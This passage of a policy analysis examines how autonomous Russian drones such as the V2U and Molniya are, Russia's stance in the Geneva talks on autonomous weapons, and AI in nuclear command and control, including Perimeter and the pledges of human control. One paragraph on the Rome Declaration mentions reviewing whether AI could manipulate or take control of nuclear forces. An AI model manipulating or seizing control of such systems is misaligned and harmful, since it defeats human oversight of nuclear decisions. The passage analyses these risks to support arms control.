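Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. V2Us also carry an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI on machines. Together with that computer and a trained vision model, the missing modem is decent evidence that the later V2Us find their own targets. The missing modem alone would be weak evidence, since a drone without one could fly to fixed coordinates.

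The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked together. But Ukrainian forces were still finding modems in V2Us a month or two later, so an operator may have redirected the group. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by wing markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

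### How much of the autonomy is real

Two earlier studies described less autonomy. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a 2023 study of Russian defence AI by Katarzyna Zysk of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, described obstacles including sanctions, the loss of specialists and dependence on foreign technology. In *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (CNAS, May 2024), Samuel Bendett, who co-wrote CNA's 2021 survey, described armed forces that wanted AI largely to process data and speed up commanders' decisions, with people still in charge of using force.

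The analysts disagree partly because Zysk and Bendett wrote before anyone had examined a V2U, and partly because each analyst looked in different places. The obstacles Zysk describes explain Kronshtadt's failure very well but matter less to volunteers building plywood drones from commercial parts. Even the army's large command projects seem to have become more modest. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), Russia no longer prioritizes building a single, comprehensive automated command system.

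Analysts still disagree about whether Russia has moved from weapons that complete an attack chosen by a person to weapons that select their own targets. The evidence varies considerably between systems.

| System | Evidence on autonomy | Scale | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (Kronshtadt) | Captured drones lacked advanced onboard computing | Repeatedly shot down in use | Nearly everything |
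| Lancet (ZALA) | An operator's account of AI in the final approach | About 400 launches in September 2025 | Launch and target |
| Molniya | Homing by machine vision | About 2,200 launches of Molniya-2 in the same month | Launch, search area and target |
| V2U | AI computer on board, no modem in late 2025 | Unknown | Launch and probably search area |

Recovered hardware is the best check on manufacturers' claims because it shows what a drone carried, including any radio, but only some components are good evidence of autonomy. Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant components from Russian drones in a Ukrainian intelligence database, but the total includes every processor that could theoretically support AI. Swiss firms supplied more than a fifth of those processors. Most of these are presumably STMicroelectronics microcontrollers, which keep ordinary hobby drones level and are far too weak for serious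 machine vision. Nvidia's Jetson modules are much stronger evidence, and investigators have found them in a V2U, a Shahed-136 and a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

A drone's hardware shows what it could do, so the next step is to check how it behaves over many attacks. ZALA advertised a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian sea drone as proof of the Lancet's improved guidance. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering. One video can rarely settle whether a drone guided itself, but a pattern of attacks by drones with no working link to an operator would be much stronger evidence.

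Production numbers help distinguish weapons in use from those only shown at exhibitions. The launch figures in the table are rough at best, because they come from www1.ru, the Russian site whose headline oversold Yandex's model. Still, the gap between Molniya and Lancet launches is large, and the prices make it plausible. A Lancet costs about $50,000, while a Molniya costs between $300 and $5,000 depending on its equipment. At those prices, 2,200 Molniyas would have cost at most $11 million, against $20 million for 400 Lancets.

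The effort is fragile because it depends on imported chips. U.S. companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units that Bondar counted. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the components, although China has become the main route for Western chips into Russia. Tighter controls would probably hurt the V2U more than the basic Molniya, whose designers chose parts that are hard to restrict.

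The same checks apply to new announcements. In October 2026 a deputy defence minister spoke of plans for tank units without crews, Kommersant reported. Someone may still drive such tanks remotely, so the plan is not yet evidence of autonomy.

### Russia's position in the Geneva talks

The main talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that a ban would be premature, a position that has changed little since CNA's analysts surveyed it in 2021.

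Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, told Interfax in October 2026 that "we do not see convincing grounds for introducing additional restrictions". He argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full and that it binds people, not weapons. He cited Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are legal. He also said that states should agree on what "artificial intelligence" means before regulating its military use.

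Postnikov also said that the countries calling for an immediate ban generally do no serious work in the field. He dismissed the Western idea of "responsible use" of military AI as a way for a few countries to preserve their lead, and called limits on legitimate innovation unacceptable.

Some of this is fair, since a country without such weapons gives up less by banning them and the definitions are difficult. The argument from existing law is weaker. Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons and does not oblige it to publish the result, so nobody outside Russia can tell whether a lawyer ever reviewed the V2U.

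Postnikov was much happier with the report a CCW expert group adopted by consensus in September. It contained the first working definition of LAWS and, he said, took full account of Russia's priorities. He wanted discussion to continue within the CCW from 2027 to 2031.

At the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November, most parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Kommersant, citing Reuters, reported that Washington preferred a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed Russia for the delay.

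Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the final night. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol, the CCW's form of binding treaty. At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. On 21 November the parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without settling whether it would be binding. Kommersant described the result as a postponement to 2028.

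Løvold favours a treaty and heard some of these details second-hand from closed meetings. But his account fits what Postnikov said a month earlier, and the Russian press also reported that Moscow had opposed the demands. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, likewise attributes the collapse to Russian objections.

Russia shares responsibility for the outcome with the United States, which also opposed binding rules. Even without Russia, a conference would probably not have produced a treaty mandate. But Russia alone seems responsible for the last deletions.

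### Whether rules on autonomous weapons need Russia

Rules on a weapon may not hold, even among the countries that accept them, if a major user stays out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. Autonomy would be even harder to give up because it counters jamming, and Ukraine could hardly renounce homing drones while Russia launches thousands of them. The mine treaty also shows that such rules can achieve something, since it made mines disreputable and more than 160 countries remain in it, though few of them expect to fight Russia.

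Russia also spreads these weapons to other countries. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Russian-made Geran-2 drones against the United Arab Emirates in 2026 and that Russia has discussed making Lancets in India. An agreement without Russia would not bind a country that is willing to supply these weapons.

How much Russia's absence from safety dialogues matters depends on the rule under discussion. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would cover the V2U but not the Molniya, because a person picks the Molniya's target. A requirement that someone always be able to call off an attack would cover both, and would remove the main reason for giving the Molniya its software. Russia might one day find the narrower rule tolerable enough to accept. Either rule would be hard to verify, since drones that look identical from outside may differ only in a modem or a few lines of code.

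Russia can block an agreement in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because the CCW decides by consensus, and it could do so even if it had no drones. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one there or in a separate conference, as other governments did for mines. They would get clearer rules, but Russia would not be bound by them.

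China might have more influence on Moscow than the majority does. In February 2024, Chinese and Russian officials discussed doctrine and initiatives on the military use of AI, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement that Bondar cites. The consultations are evidence of a track 1 channel, but not of joint weapons or a common position. China has repeatedly stressed the need for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few limits as possible.

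## Judging Russia's part in nuclear risk

Russia and the United States own more than four-fifths of the world's nuclear warheads. Russia's arsenal would make it just as important to talks on nuclear command and control even if Sber and Yandex had never trained a model. The quality of Russian AI does affect how likely a mistake is. A weak AI industry could make Russia more dangerous, because an army that fears falling behind may install software it hasn't properly tested.

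*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports on a project that compared the views of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of past, present and future European leaders, ran the project with US State Department funding. The ELN commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, then held two workshops. At the second, experts from all five countries worked through crises in which one side believed its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command.

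Saltini found that all five nuclear-weapon states see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also stress human oversight, but it is unclear how far they agree on what that means. Nuclear command systems have used simple rule-based software since the Cold War. Saltini worried more about newer models, which are opaque and can produce wrong outputs with high confidence, and proposed that the five states agree to a moratorium on using high-risk models in nuclear command.

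The Russian review, Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023), relies mainly on military journals for early warning and command, and on international relations journals for arms control. Shakirov notes that the experts writing in the two sets of journals only occasionally overlap. The journals are good evidence of what Russian officers and scholars discuss, but much weaker evidence of what the armed forces have installed.

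### Early warning and advice to leaders

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. A modern neural network could make the same kind of error, and the officer on duty would be less likely to work out why.

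Russian doctrine gives warning data a large role. The nuclear policy that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading towards it. The policy also covers a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without triggering a nuclear response, so the policy leaves room for judgement. People or software must still distinguish an ordinary raid from the start of a more serious attack. The claim that Russia already uses machine learning for this is an inference from its interest in the technology and the amount of data involved.

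Russian interest in AI advice is better documented. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025), a peer-reviewed case study of Russia, quotes a 2021 statement by experts at a defence ministry research centre. They wanted support for decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, "definitely using AI as a tool" for analysis, while officials made the final choice. In December 2022 Putin told the defence ministry's board to integrate AI at every level of military decision-making. Both statements describe what Russia wants, and Zatsepina makes no claim about what it has put into operation.

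In one of the more concrete projects in Shakirov's paper, researchers built a model that weighs diagnostic features of weapons and equipment, for use in the Strategic Missile Forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists maintenance among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear forces. But participants thought decision support could carry extreme risks.

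Those risks would remain even if officials made the final choice. A president with ten minutes to decide would depend on a briefing that software may have compiled, and might see only the options the software generated. AI could also help by speeding up analysis, which would leave more time to think, but that benefit would be lost if both sides used the extra time to act sooner.

### Perimeter and Poseidon

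The best-known system for automated nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, which many Western writers call the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union put it on duty in 1985 so that its forces could retaliate even if a first strike killed the leadership. It is less automatic than the nickname suggests. David Hoffman described how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it.

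In a crisis, Soviet leaders could authorize a launch in advance by activating Perimeter. Officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the leadership and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both had happened, the officers would launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but did not build it.

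Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, still existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he had repositioned two nuclear submarines. The system's existence, rough design and use as a threat are on record, but any claim that AI now runs it is speculation.

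Yarynich thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The argument is reasonable as long as the sensors work and the officers in the bunker can refuse to launch. If software replaced the officers, leaders would still have a reason to wait, but nobody in the bunker could notice that something was wrong. The software would also have no data from a real nuclear exchange to learn from.

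Autonomous delivery systems raise a different problem. *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript from the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, records an American complaint that Russia had just tested Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Putin had announced both tests. How much Poseidon does on its own has to be inferred, but it is fairly safe to infer that it navigates itself, since seawater blocks most radio signals.

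A person would presumably still order Poseidon's launch, as with any missile. A ballistic missile can't be recalled, but it arrives within about half an hour. Poseidon might travel for days, long enough for the two governments to settle the crisis before it reached the coast. It is not publicly known whether Russia could stop it in that time.

### When a nuclear force looks vulnerable

AI in conventional weapons could also push Russia towards nuclear use. Shakirov found that Russian authors worried about AI-enabled drones striking nuclear forces or their command posts. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked air bases housing nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal continued using AI. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the attack showed that the fear was realistic.

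A government that thinks an enemy can find and destroy its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) argues that better surveillance mainly threatens China, which relies on mobile land-based missiles, and matters less for Russia, which relies more on submarines. That probably understates Russia's exposure, because Russia also keeps a large part of its land-based force on road-mobile launchers, which survive by being hard to find. There is no public evidence that anyone can track all of these launchers with AI, but Russia would have a reason to use its weapons early if its planners merely believed that the United States was close to doing so.

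Here the AI that matters is American or Ukrainian, so Russia's own technical level has almost no bearing on the danger.

Zatsepina's main argument leads to a similar conclusion. The Russian word usually translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence mostly means threatening a response, while the Russian idea also includes taking the initiative with military and non-military measures, in peacetime as well as war. It also deliberately uses uncertainty, and the 2024 policy refers to keeping an adversary unsure about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

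If Russia moved some missile launchers out of their bases to warn NATO off, an American system trained on Western assumptions might classify the move as preparation for a strike and recommend a higher alert. Russian software could then treat that alert as confirmation of hostile intent. Both systems would be working as designed, and officers might trust them because they seemed more objective than a colleague.

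Zatsepina acknowledges that analysts already misread Russia without computers, so AI would mostly make an old mistake faster and more persuasive. A model trained on Russian doctrine might also interpret Russia better than a tired officer would. Zatsepina accepts that AI could be stabilising in theory but doubts that it would be under present conditions, because the benefits depend on transparency and trust. The article is conceptual and does not measure risk, but it gives Washington a reason to talk to Moscow about AI even if no Russian nuclear system uses it.

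### Pledges and votes

The United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper for the NPT's 2022 review conference, to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 wording is stronger because it also covers the software that informs a leader, while the 2024 wording would allow AI to do everything except make the decision.

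UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble cites the pledge by China and the United States and the position of France and Britain, but nothing from Russia, and asks other states for similar declarations.

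The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and three abstained. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, names the three in its commentary *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

| State | Pledge of human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
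|---|---|---|
| United States | With Britain and France, 2022; with China, 2024 | Against |
| United Kingdom | With the United States and France, 2022 | Against |
| France | With the United States and Britain, 2022 | Against |
| China | With the United States, 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | None cited in the resolution | Against |
| India | None cited in the resolution | Abstained |
| Pakistan | None cited in the resolution | Abstained |
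| Israel | None cited in the resolution | Against |
| North Korea | None cited in the resolution | Against |

Russia's vote is therefore poor evidence that it wants machines to control nuclear weapons. France and Britain also voted against the resolution, even though it cited their own pledge with approval. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States opposed this resolution and a broader one on military AI, which it said risked leading to "a global governance regime".

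The Russian delegate explained the vote in advance, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia thought it counterproductive to discuss AI in nuclear systems separately from strategic stability, and wanted the discussion to be mainly among nuclear-armed states. It also called the resolution premature because countries do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

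Russia's complaint about definitions is convenient, but it has some merit. Two years earlier, Shakirov found that experts lacked a common vocabulary even within countries, and suggested adding AI terms to the P5's existing nuclear glossary. But the other four P5 states made their pledges without a common vocabulary, and a pledge that a person will decide on nuclear use needs very little technical language.

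Zatsepina, citing Shakirov, writes that Russian military and political circles seem to agree that people should keep full control, although Russians still debate automating parts of early warning and command. Russia's stated views are therefore close to those of the other four, but it has not made the formal promise.

### Separate talks or one big negotiation

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly invited Russia and China to promise human control of nuclear weapons. Alex Brideau of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggested a reason for Moscow's likely silence in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. He said Russia wasn't necessarily planning to give AI a role in controlling these weapons, but might want to add the question to the list of security issues it wants Washington to negotiate. Russia's statement at the UN seventeen months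 later fits his account well, though it doesn't prove a bargaining motive.

Russia repeatedly refused arms control talks during the war in Ukraine, saying it could not separate issues of strategic stability from one another. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, saw this as a reason to keep AI out of existing nuclear forums for now. If diplomats brought AI into the P5's regular meetings, states might refuse to discuss command systems until they got concessions on missiles. Imbrie and Kania's 2019 proposal to add AI to US-Russian strategic talks runs the same risk.

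Rand preferred a new expert forum, modelled on the Geneva group that discusses autonomous weapons. It would start with narrow technical topics, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for arms control verification. This would make discussion calmer, but it depends on a separation that Russia has since rejected. The Geneva group isn't an encouraging model either, since by Rand's account it still hadn't agreed in 2024 on how to define autonomous weapons.

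China's conduct suggests that such links can weaken. In the same GZERO article, Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group thought Beijing might hesitate to make a pledge because Washington would not promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Xi made the pledge six months later, although the United States still had not made that promise. A short statement demands little of either side, and two leaders who want something to announce may set aside other disputes to make one. Detailed limits on warning systems would be much harder to separate from those disputes.

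In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, argues for talks now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment to human control. He also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

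Kimball blames the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Russia or China, but American diplomats told the UN in November 2025 that Russia and China had not engaged. Putin had offered that September to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. This counts against the American account, although the offer would not have addressed AI.

Some of these measures depend on Russia more than others. The United States can review its safeguards alone, and it would benefit from a promise of human control even if Russia never made one, though much of the danger would remain. A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would probably fail without Russia, because no American government would give up such attacks against an adversary that kept the option.

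### Unofficial talks and the proposed summit

Experts have kept talking even though their governments stopped. The Normandy P5 Initiative brought together specialists from all five countries between January 2022 and December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, ran four in-person roundtables, held online meetings and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. Political figures, military officials and AI specialists attended the last roundtable, in Geneva. Russians were still taking part nearly three years into the war, which is an achievement in itself.

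The initiative also produced a draft framework. The Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the initiative, published it with the Strategic Foresight Group. The framework would keep launch commands physically separate from early warning and decision support, and ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and the poisoning of their data. States would audit their own systems, because outsiders can hardly inspect an algorithm the way they inspect a missile. The five governments have not adopted the framework. Their official dialogue for nuclear experts, which began in 2009, did not cover AI at the time.

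The framework's drafters thought that a joint declaration should be achievable because all five states had already made such statements, alone or in small groups. This seems too generous to Russia, since the General Assembly cited statements from only the other four. A better precedent is the January 2022 statement, in which all five leaders said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Russia is evidently able to sign a general declaration with its rivals, but signing one changes little by itself.

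The Rome Declaration of July 2026 goes further, calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for longer decision times, better crisis communications and reviews of whether AI could manipulate or take control of nuclear forces. A Nobel laureates' assembly adopted it at a meeting centred on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, attended by more than 200 people, including scientists, policymakers and religious leaders. The declaration has moral authority but does not bind any government. Kimball cites it in support of his case and spoke at a panel in the same week, so the two are not independent sources.

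The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that governments start with measures they already know how to carry out, without waiting for a treaty. They could test hotlines regularly, agree how to report AI-related incidents and notify one another of exercises involving autonomous systems. The commentary also recommends that the P5, to which Russia belongs by right, agree on how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

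If the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met, they could decide on a pledge faster than any of these forums. On 21 October 2026 Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia, the United States and China were hypothetically ready for such a meeting but had not agreed on the topics, Kommersant reported. According to Peskov, the Americans wanted to discuss nuclear disarmament and the Chinese did not. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, quoted him as saying that Russia was ready either way. His account presents Moscow favourably, and neither outlet reported him mentioning AI.
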